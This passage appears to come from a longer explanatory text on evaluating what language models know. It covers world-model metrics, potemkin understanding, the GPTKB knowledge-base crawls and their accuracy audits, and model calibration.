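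Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models a few words matched to positions in a small grid world, then asked about words they had left out. As a control, which other tests could copy, they scrambled the matches. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models coped with unseen words even when the world was rotated, but not when the matches were scrambled. Rotation keeps the relations between directions, so a model that represents those relations can work out the missing words. No model could work them out from scrambled matches, so success there would have pointed to a flaw in the test.

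A matching geometry, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the output changes. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma models, they found features that are more active for words that people rate as more closely related to, for example, the senses or social life. When they strengthened one of these features, the model mentioned more properties of that kind.

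### Comparing with human ratings

Psychologists have collected such ratings, called norms, for tens of thousands of words. A participant might rate how strongly she experiences *thunder* by hearing, or how pleasant *holiday* is. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared LLMs' ratings with two large collections of these norms. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, the LLMs' ratings agreed strongly with people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, and less strongly on those that do. This would make sense if people write more fully about how sad a funeral is than about how a lemon feels in the hand.

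Ratings show only what a model can supply when someone names the feature. Chlapanis and colleagues also repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties that came to mind for abstract words such as *justice*. In the first, 21 models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the properties into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal association (words that tend to go with the noun).

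The score depends on whether the shares vary across words as they do for people. Suppose feelings make up 60% of what people list for *grief*, 30% for *justice* and 10% for *theory*. A model with shares of 40%, 20% and 7% mentions feelings less often than people do, but its correlation with them is almost 1. Reversing the model's shares to 7%, 20% and 40% leaves their average unchanged but lowers the correlation to −0.97.

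Averaged over the four categories, the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the correlations were about 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did not reliably do better. When the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

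The gap may look larger than it is. The human figures compare the averages of two groups, and one person's list would match a group average much less closely. Ten runs of one model may be more like ten lists from one person than lists from ten people. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models resemble each other more than they resemble people. Translation can't be the whole explanation either, because although the first experiment compared English answers with data on German words, the second gave much the same result.

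The models did far better on ratings. When models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models came closer to that ceiling. A model may therefore have information about how a concept relates to feelings without mentioning it in a list of four properties. The low scores on free listing are better evidence of what models tend to say than of what their concepts contain.

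Human norms measure how much a model resembles people, not whether it is right. In Collier and colleagues' test of everyday physical facts, at least 15% of participants did no better than chance on questions about parts, such as whether a core is part of an apple, although every participant had at least a master's degree. A model that matched those participants would look more human than one that followed the researchers' answer key perfectly, but it would disagree with the key on about half of these questions.

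People's responses are the right standard for some features because those features depend on people. Whether two colours look alike depends on who is looking, so human perception is a sensible standard for Abdou's colour words. The latitude of Vienna doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so people's answers can only be evidence of it. An examiner who uses norms should say, for each feature, whether she is treating the ratings as the fact itself or as evidence for it.

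### Merging and separating histories

A model's behaviour can also be compared with the rules of a small, fully known world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such worlds as deterministic finite automata, which have a finite number of states and a rule that fixes which state each move leads to. On a street map, the state includes the car's position, and a move is a step in some direction.

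A street has four crossings, A, B, C and D, from west to east, and every trip starts at A. "East" and "East, East, West" both lead to B, so a model that represents the street correctly should allow the same moves after either history. "East, East" leads to C. The next move from either B or C can be East or West, so testing single moves can't show whether the model has confused the two crossings. Testing pairs of moves can, because going East twice is legal from B, where it ends at D, but from C the second step would run off the end of the street.

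Vafa and colleagues turn these two requirements into scores:

- *Compression precision* uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 0 if the model accepts some continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second, and 1 otherwise.
- *Distinction recall* uses histories that lead to different states. It is the share of the continuations that really separate the two states, such as "East, East" for B and C, that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
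- *Distinction precision* is the share of the continuations on which the model separates the two histories that really do separate the states.

An examiner needs both kinds of score. For example, a model might always allow both East and West. On a street with 1,000 crossings, both moves are legal at 998, so the model almost always makes a legal move without tracking its position. It treats all histories alike, so its compression precision is a perfect 1. But it also accepts "East, East" after both of the histories above, and its distinction recall is 0.

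For a realistic test, Vafa and colleagues used the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next direction in a route. They trained one on the shortest routes, one on shortest routes altered slightly to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the city. In the scores below, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%.

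| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent on the older tests, shown in the first two columns of scores. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, even though a probe could identify that place from the model's activations 91% of the time.

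Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could, but the map for the random-walk model still needed streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone do not explain the random-walk model's distorted map.

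The shortest-route model's flaws had practical effects when it had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its moves were detours, even though its compression precision was only 0.50. A model with a low compression score can therefore still produce valid routes after detours.

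The low distinction scores may partly reflect the routes the models were trained on. A model that has seen only shortest routes would tend to give a legal but wasteful turn less than a 1% probability, so it would score badly on recall even with a perfect map. This doesn't explain the poor compression scores, because two trips in the same state (in the taxi test, the same intersection and destination) have the same best way to continue.

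The researchers found a similar pattern in LLMs with a puzzle about three people and three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" give the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The eight models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

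The method's main limit is that someone has to know every state and every rule. This is possible for streets, board games and seating plans, but nobody has a complete set of states and rules for the concept of justice or for cookery.

### What a model learns from a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2025) proposed the inductive bias probe, which trains an already trained model a little further on a new task and tests how it generalizes, rather than checking which moves it allows. On the four-crossing street, an examiner could train a model to answer *red* after "East". If the model organizes histories by location, it should then also tend to answer *red* after "East, East, West", because both histories lead to B. If it also answers *red* after "East, East", which leads to C, it may have grouped histories by which next moves are legal,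 since B and C allow the same ones.

In the best-known test, a transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' paths accurately. Researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces on the planets. The formula that best fitted its predictions was not Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. A model that had organized the orbits around Newton's mechanics should have learned this task easily.

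However, the further training makes the result harder to interpret. It changes the model, and a different training method or number of examples might produce a different pattern. The examiner also has to choose the new tasks and the states they depend on, and needs access to the weights or to a service that will train the model. A poor result shows that the model didn't readily apply the expected structure to the new task, but the structure might still be somewhere in the network.

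### Definition against use

For most concepts, then, an examiner has neither an automaton nor a map to compare them with. She could ask for a definition, but this may be a less reliable test for an AI system than it usually is for people. A person who can say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognize one and write one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few well-chosen questions can expose a person's misconception because people make consistent mistakes. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make that mistake both in her definition and in her poems.

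*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of these items such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on the set agrees with it everywhere. An LLM has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere. The term refers to Potemkin villages, supposedly façades with no houses behind them.

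The researchers used each concept's definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as *slant rhyme*, *Pareto optimality* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones under set constraints, and editing texts to fit or not fit the concept.

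The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for production and 0.40 for editing. The production and editing rates are ordinary error rates, but the classification rate is double the error rate. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so doubling makes 1 the rate for guessing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

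*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give people the same tasks, so they have no human error rate. The objection is strong against their claim that the pattern is inhuman, but weaker against their error rates, because testing whether a model can use *slant rhyme* doesn't require knowing how many students can't. The post also complains that doubling inflates the results. This is fair for classification, but the post then halves all three rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

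Some of the failures may also come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than a poor understanding of the concepts. A model might have to construct a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs, and someone who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake doing that. Gemini 2.0 failed every production task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none in psychology, but each of these results is based on only about ten answers.

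Mancoridis and colleagues also asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept and later judge their own work. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A person who consistently misunderstood a concept would still accept their own examples of it, so these contradictions suggest that the model does not apply one stable concept. They could also be ordinary slips in writing or judging the examples.

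### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026. The nearest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, accept their own work on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had produced a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had deliberately produced an invalid one. The earlier 11% corresponds to 0.78 on this scale, midway between the two averages. The concepts and prompts differ too much for the comparison to measure progress, but the models clearly still contradicted themselves.

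The more consistent models were not more reliable either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjustment for medical exam scores. This result comes from differences between only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, which would raise their consistency without improving their concepts.

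Other researchers have found the same split between stating a rule and following it. In *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), models correctly explained how to compare decimals such as 9.11 and 9.90 but did not make such comparisons reliably. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out the rules of invented physical worlds and then rewrite them in a form they could apply. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five runs, both times because it stated a rule correctly but then dropped or distorted it in the rewrite. GPT-5.5 failed three runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro four, mostly at other stages. Five runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the problem still occurred in leading models in mid-2026.

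A correct definition is therefore weak evidence of an accurate concept. Suppose a model can reliably use 60 of 100 concepts, and correctly defines 59 of those 60 and 35 of the other 40. It gets 94 definitions right, about the rate that Mancoridis and colleagues found. The chance that it can use a concept it has defined correctly is 59/94, or 63%, compared with 60% before the definition was tested. A few correct classifications may not help much more, since adding them to the definition test improved the models' later performance only modestly. An examiner would do better to spend most of her questions on the kinds of cases the system will handle in use, and to include near misses, such as, for haiku, a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables.

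## Having the model write out what it knows

Most of the tests so far start with items an examiner picked, so they miss whatever she didn't think to ask about. She could instead have the model write out everything it knows and then check the result. That won't fit in one reply, but a program can ask about one thing at a time and use each answer to find what to ask about next. Researchers at TU Dresden and other German institutions developed GPTKB, the most advanced method for getting such an inventory from an LLM. KB stands for knowledge base, a structured collection of facts such as Wikidata.

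### From one name to millions of triples

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started from a single entity, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote about linking documents together in 1945. Their program has four steps:

1. It asks the model for all the facts it knows about the entity, written as triples. The request suggests 50 to 100 or more facts for a very popular subject and 5 or 10 for a less popular one. If the model doesn't know the subject, it should return an empty list.
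2. It asks the same model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as people, organizations and works of art, and which are dates, numbers or phrases.
3. It puts each new named entity in a queue and repeats the first two steps for it.
4. After the crawl stops, it merges different names for the same thing.

When asked about Bush, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) gave MIT as his affiliation and Everett, Massachusetts, as his birthplace. The program then asked about MIT and Everett because both are named entities. It would not have asked about his date of birth, because a date is not a named entity. The crawl reached Alan Turing two steps from Bush, and Kyoto and the Boston Tea Party within three. By the tenth layer, where the researchers stopped, the program had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million. The other answers were empty because the model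 either did not recognize the subject or did not classify it as a named entity.

The fourth step is necessary because the model words its answers differently from one request to the next. It used 788,000 names for relations, including *instanceOf*, *isA* and *InstanceOf*. The program merged rarer names into more common ones with similar vectors, which left 567,000. It merged two entries for people if they had the same birth date, similar names and enough identical triples, but it didn't merge entries for other kinds of entity. The river Elbe therefore stayed in the inventory under at least five names, with a length of 1,094 km under three of them and 1,091 km under two.

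The total of 101 million triples probably also reflects the wording of the request, not just what the model knew. The request mentions the numbers 10 and 50. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest have close to 10 or 50.

### Three editions

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) redesigned the method for version 2.0, which appeared in August 2026. In that version, GPT-5.1 supplies the facts, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini picks out the named entities and matches duplicates.

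| | First edition | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplying the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Entities found in Wikidata (samples) | 37% | 43% | 63% |

The crawls don't show that GPT-5.1 knows less than half as much as GPT-4o-mini, because none of the three ran to completion. The first two stopped after ten layers, and the third stopped after querying roughly a million entities. The first edition also counts only entities that the model described, while the 1.6 million in version 2.0 include about 600,000 that appeared in another entity's triple but were still in the queue. The number of facts suggested in the request for a very popular subject also fell, from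 50–100 to 25–50.

The most important change is in what counts as one entity. The earlier editions mostly identify an entity by its name, so they combine the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* into one entity and count *Île-de-France* and *Île-de-France region* as two. Version 2.0 gives each entity an identification number, a one-sentence description and a list of alternative names.

Suppose the crawl already has an entry for the city of Munich when GPT-5.1 returns the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), which refers to the film. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and has GPT-5-mini check whether this Munich is one of them. An actor's notable work is unlikely to be a city, so GPT-5-mini should reject the match. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the film, and the program uses it to compare the film again, but only with entities that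 have exactly the same name. This helps with very common names, such as *Faculty of Law*, which 309 entities share.

If the researchers had counted each distinct name as one entity, as before, the same crawl would have had 2,316,275 entities, or 45% more. It would also have confused 131,990 entities with others of the same name. For example, counting by name gives 365 members of the eurozone and version 2.0 gives 30, while the correct number is 21.

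Hu and his coauthors checked four kinds of decision by hand, 100 cases of each. The program was right in 98 of the cases where it merged mentions with the same name and 91 of those where it merged mentions with different names. One error combined the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino with a Holy Roman Empress, because both were called Eleonora Gonzaga. All 100 pairs that it kept apart despite a shared name were different entities. For the fourth kind, the checkers looked for duplicates of 100 entities under other names and found none for 95. They compared each entity only with the 20 most similar names, so they may have missed some duplicates. False merges lower the entity count and attribute the facts about two things to one, while false splits raise the count without adding any knowledge.

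### What "true" and "plausible" mean

Nobody can check 100 million triples, so the researchers checked samples. For the first edition, a program took 1,000 triples and searched the web for the subject and object of each. It passed snippets from the top five pages to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, which had to judge the triple from the snippets alone. A triple is *true* if the snippets support it, *plausible* if it is consistent with them but not stated in them, and *false* if they contradict it. A fourth label, *implausible*, is rarely used and applies to a triple that fits badly with the evidence.

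The result was 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Even if every "true" and "false" verdict was right, the first edition's accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. *Plausible* here means the check did not settle the question, and some made-up claims will always end up in that category. For example, the entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham is mostly correct but includes a made-up spouse, which is hard to refute because web pages rarely state who someone is not married to.

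| Edition and judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, model with fixed searches | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
| Version 1.5, model with fixed searches | 75.5% | 5.0% | not used | 19.5% |
| Version 2.0, human | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Version 2.0, model with its own searches and a description | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Version 2.0, as above without the description | 80.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

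Some of the improvement comes from better models. In an early comparison on about 20,000 entities per model, web snippets confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. But the check also changed for version 2.0, when the judge wrote its own search queries and received the description of the subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that removing the description lowered the share of true triples from 92.8% to 80.0%. The description may help the judge identify which Munich a triple is about. It may also lead the judge to accept mistakes, since GPT-5.1 wrote both the description and the triple. Without the description, the score is only 4.5 points above version 1.5's, so much of the apparent gain between the two versions may come from the changed check.

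Whether a triple is marked *plausible* or *false* depends heavily on the judge. On version 2.0's triples, Llama 4 Scout with fixed searches marked none as plausible and 19.9% as false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own searches, marked 19.2% and 11.7% as plausible, and both marked under 2% as false. The three judges agreed much more closely on the share of true triples, which ranged from 76% to 84%. That share is therefore the best single figure to report from these checks, along with the name of the judge.

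### The audit of version 1.5

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), some of whom built version 1.5, examined it in more detail in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They estimated its accuracy at 75%, and a separate manual check of 100 triples gave the same figure. Accuracy hardly changed as the crawl got further from Bush, although fewer of the entities were in Wikidata. Accuracy by subject ranged from 68% for sports to 76% for locations.

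The auditors contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the right answer is always among the options. For GPTKB, the model has to produce dozens of facts about a subject without any options, so it would probably make more errors even with the same knowledge.

They also collected 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the object was wrong. One named William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. Nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program had merged relations that it should have kept separate. One triple gives a television series a "method" that is actually its ID number in a film database. GPT-4.1 may have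 stated that fact correctly before the program altered it, so the 75% measures the whole procedure, not just the model.

### New coverage or invention?

In the first edition, 63% of the entities had no match in Wikidata. A coverage test against Wikidata would not count these, but counting them all as extra coverage would be worse, because the model can invent entities. The first edition contains a series of fictional police officers with made-up numbers, including *Officer K.I.T.T. XV* and *Officer K.I.T.T. XVI*. It also contains an *Agent 71* and an *Agent 72*. A crawl could continue the officer series indefinitely, adding triples for each new officer.

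The researchers searched the web for each sampled entity and found evidence that 74% of them exist. Only 37% were in Wikidata, so at least another 37% were confirmed but missing from it. Some of these may be duplicates, such as a fourth or fifth name for the Elbe, which the model didn't invent but which don't add coverage.

Version 2.0 gives a better answer because it has fewer duplicates. Of 1,000 sampled entities, 36.8% were absent from Wikidata. Human checkers confirmed that 90.5% of the absent ones exist, judged 4.9% plausible and found no evidence for 4.6%. About a third of all the entities are therefore real things that Wikidata lacks, which would be about 530,000 in the whole inventory. Under 2% are absent from Wikidata and have no supporting evidence. Most of the absent entities in this version do seem to be additional coverage, but confirming that something exists doesn't confirm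 the triples about it, as the McKinley example shows.

Version 2.0 covers only about 1% of Wikidata, since about a million of its entities are among the well over 100 million there. This is a poor estimate of what GPT-5.1 knows, because the crawl was unfinished and more than a third of Wikidata's entries are scholarly articles.

### Does the crawl end, and would a second one match?

A full crawl is too expensive to repeat many times. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, instead ran small crawls on three subjects: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They changed the request so the model would return nothing about entities outside the subject. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs on each subject ended because the queue was empty. A Babylon run took about three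 hours and produced about 1,670 named entities.

Other models behaved very differently on Babylon:

| Model | Finished? | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 737 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not within 96 hours | 190,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not within 96 hours | 440,000 |
| Teuken 7B | Not within 96 hours | 5,199 |

Llama 4 Scout listed about 600 times as many entities as Llama 3.3, but that doesn't mean it knows 600 times as much about Babylon. The crawls that didn't finish were full of invented Wikidata numbers and entities from the wrong period, such as Iraq's central bank. Teuken also kept adding the syllable *mu* to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. These models are old, but the same could happen with a newer one, and a single such subject would keep a general crawl running forever.

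The number of entities the same model produced also varied by language. GPT-4.1-mini produced 412 entities about Babylon in Turkish and 11,759 in Italian, and the Italian, German and French runs had not finished after 96 hours. Many of the Italian entries were variations on one another, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

To compare two runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities in both by the number in either. If one run lists *Hammurabi*, *Marduk Temple* and *Nebuchadnezzar*, and another lists *Hammurabi* and *Temple of Marduk*, they share one exact name out of four, so the score is 0.25. Repeated Babylon runs with identical settings averaged 0.33. At that score, two lists of 1,670 names have about 830 in common, or half of each list. The scores were higher for the narrower subjects, at 0.41 for the television series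 and 0.51 for the share index.

The exact score understates agreement in cases like the temple of Marduk. But even when the researchers also accepted names with very similar vectors, only about 58% of the Babylon entities had a match in the other run. The total number of entities varied by only about 12% from run to run, so comparing totals alone would make the inventory seem much more repeatable than it is.

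Some of the differences between runs come from how the crawl works. If the entity that would have led to the Mesopotamian goddess Tashmetum never comes up in a run, the model is never asked about her, even if it could describe her. The amount of detail also varies. One run returned 14 triples about Hammurabi, and another returned those 14 plus 26 more. The quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements had an exact score of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata. Repeated runs therefore agree more on well-known entities than on the obscure ones that make up most of a large inventory.

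Changing the seed made no noticeable difference. Ten runs, each from a different seed, including Hammurabi and the Hanging Gardens, overlapped as much as ten runs from the same seed. This supports the decision to start the full crawls from Vannevar Bush, although a small subject is easier to cover from any starting point than the whole world is.

Keeping only the entities that several runs share makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski compared the entities common to three runs with those common to another three, 75% had a close match instead of 58%. However, this cut the list from 1,670 entities to between 564 and 689. They didn't check whether the facts were true, and agreement between runs can't establish that.

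### Interviewing a model about one subject

GPTKB follows links to any subject. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a program that stays on one subject and keeps querying the model until its answers add little new information. The program collects statements instead of triples, so it can record principles and methods as well as facts about named entities.

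They compared four ways of asking. The simplest repeats "What else?" In the second, the model reviews its earlier answers and looks for gaps. In the third, the program has the model divide the subject into subfields and divide those again, then asks about each of the smallest ones. In the fourth, the model answers in several roles, such as an engineer and a legal scholar. The program removes repeated statements after each turn. It stops if the turn adds fewer than three new statements, if the collection grows by less than 1%, if less than 10% of the turn's output is new, or after 15 turns.

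Dividing the subject worked best, so asking only "What else?" leaves out things the model could have stated. Yang and colleagues accept that their method has the same limitation. They define a model's *extractable knowledge frontier* as what a fixed procedure would eventually get out of it, and say this depends on the procedure.

Larger Llama 3.1 models also produced more knowledge than smaller ones, but the study's two scores need careful interpretation. *Recall* is the percentage of all distinct valid statements from the compared models that a given model supplied. Suppose model A supplies 600 valid statements and model B 400, with 300 in common. Together they have 700, so A's recall is 86% and B's is 57%. If a third model adds 300 valid statements that neither of them had, A's recall falls to 60% and B's to 40%, although neither model has changed. Recall can rank models within one comparison,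 but it doesn't measure how much of the subject they cover.

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's distinct statements that pass a final audit by DeepSeek-V3.1, which accepts facts, principles and methods and rejects fragments and empty remarks such as "Deep learning is useful". Yang and colleagues say the audit also removes hallucinations, or made-up statements. But the stated criteria concern the kind of statement, and DeepSeek-V3.1 doesn't look anything up. A precise and relevant statement with the wrong formula could pass, so the score can't replace GPTKB's imperfect web checks.

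### A record of outputs

A GPTKB triple is a statement about Bush or Munich, not about the model, but researchers treat the collected triples as an inventory of the model's knowledge. Hu and his coauthors write that *belief base* would be as good a name as *knowledge base*, since the collection contains false and contradictory statements. They also describe the collection as a lower bound on what the model knows, which is reasonable for the distinct, correct triples but not for the raw total of 101 million.

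The model answers about one entity at a time, while the program keeps the queue, removes duplicates and adds up the totals, so the model never has to survey its knowledge as a whole. The closest it comes is when it is asked for all the facts it knows about a single entity, and its answers are far from complete.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, sent the GPTKB request to 20 models and compared the answers with facts taken from Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents per entity. No model stated more than 35% of the reference facts. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score. It stated 26.4% of the reference facts, and the documents supported 67.1% of its triples. The first figure may understate what a model knows, because the model can leave out facts it knows. The second may understate its accuracy, because a true statement may be missing from the documents; 20 documents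 contain only about 41% of the information in 200. Giordano and Razniewski call what they measure *stated knowledge*, which describes what GPTKB collects more accurately than *knowledge* does.

The marriages in GPTKB also suggest that the model is not reading from a single internal list. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 16% of the spouse triples in version 1.5 appear in both directions. To check whether the rest were missing because the answers were too short, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name in only 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and made something up in the rest. Whether the model can recall a marriage therefore depends on which spouse it is asked about.

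ChatGPT's summaries of what it knows don't match the inventory either. When Ghosh and colleagues asked it how many individual people it knew, it gave no usable number, while version 1.5 lists about 1.2 million. It also said that it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the inventory has over three times as many Canadian ones. These answers may have come from a different model than the one used to build version 1.5, and an English-language crawl may favour Canada.

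A third comparison is weaker still. ChatGPT answered that it would know of more men than women, and the auditors marked this as false because version 1.5 has 1.16 women for every man. But the inventory gives a gender for only about 22% of its people. If GPT-4.1 mentions gender more often for women than for men, it could still know of more men. So part of the disagreement may come from the inventory rather than from ChatGPT's self-report.

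*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) distinguishes finding one stored fact from retrieving many and recognizing when the search is complete. In GPTKB, the crawl ends when the queue is empty or the researchers stop it, so the model never has to recognize that it has nothing left to say about the world. It does have to recognize when it doesn't know a particular subject, because the request then calls for an empty list. The numbered officers are evidence that it sometimes fails. Measuring how well models judge the limits of their knowledge requires separate tests.

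## Checking the inventory for false claims and omissions

An inventory can contain false claims and omit things the model knows. An examiner with a complete record of what the model had learned about a subject could measure both errors exactly, but no such record exists for a commercial model trained on much of the web. Gabriele Prato and colleagues invented a subject so that they would have such a record.

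### Knowing when to stop

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* tested language models on the diaries of imaginary people. Each diarist had one to eight numbered entries, and each entry listed one to eight details, such as "Time: Morning". The researchers trained the models on every entry as a separate document. They also trained them to recall all of a diarist's entries in order, using 90% of the diarists and keeping the rest for validation and testing. An answer was correct only if it reproduced every entry without a mistake and added no others.

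The models came from three families (OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5) and had at most about 3 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, as did models trained on more diarists, up to 64,000. But the smallest OPT model got worse when trained on more than 4,000 diarists, perhaps because it had no capacity left.

Accuracy also depended on the model family. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of the test questions correctly, compared with 22% for the smallest Pythia model and 13% for the smallest Flan-T5 model. The same Pythia network scored 46% when the researchers trained it from random weights instead of its published ones, so its design was not the main problem.

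Flan-T5's 13% is close to what we would expect if a model remembered every entry but stopped at random. The test had equal numbers of diarists for each entry count from one to eight, so a random stopping point is right one time in eight, or 12.5%. Flan-T5 models were also nearly perfect when a single training document contained all of a person's entries. They could store the text, but the smaller ones didn't learn how many separate entries to collect. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the two largest sets of diaries.

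The models that succeeded were no less accurate with eight entries than with one, so they had learned where each diary ended. But the entries were numbered, and a model could get the length right by learning that Tom's diary has no fifth entry, without checking everything it knew about Tom. The models had also been trained on many answers that stopped in the right place. Nobody can train an LLM this way on Hammurabi, because nobody has a list of everything the LLM knows about him. Prato and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to topics from a model's original training. The experiment shows that a network can learn when to stop, but is weak evidence that a commercial LLM does so when writing an inventory.

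### Confidence and calibration

An examiner can also have the model rate its confidence in each entry and discard the entries with low ratings. This is most useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the entries it rates at 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels.

Suppose she has 1,000 entries, each with a confidence attached. She sorts them by confidence, splits them into five groups of 200 and checks every entry.

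| Average stated confidence | Entries | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 104 | 52% | 3 points |
| 70% | 200 | 126 | 63% | 7 points |
| 80% | 200 | 134 | 67% | 13 points |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 points |
| 98% | 200 | 166 | 83% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size and every gap counted as positive:

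*ECE = Σ (entries in group / all entries) × |average confidence − accuracy|*

The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy is (3 + 7 + 13 + 15 + 15)/5, or 10.6 points. The model is overconfident in every group, and most overconfident where its stated confidence is highest.

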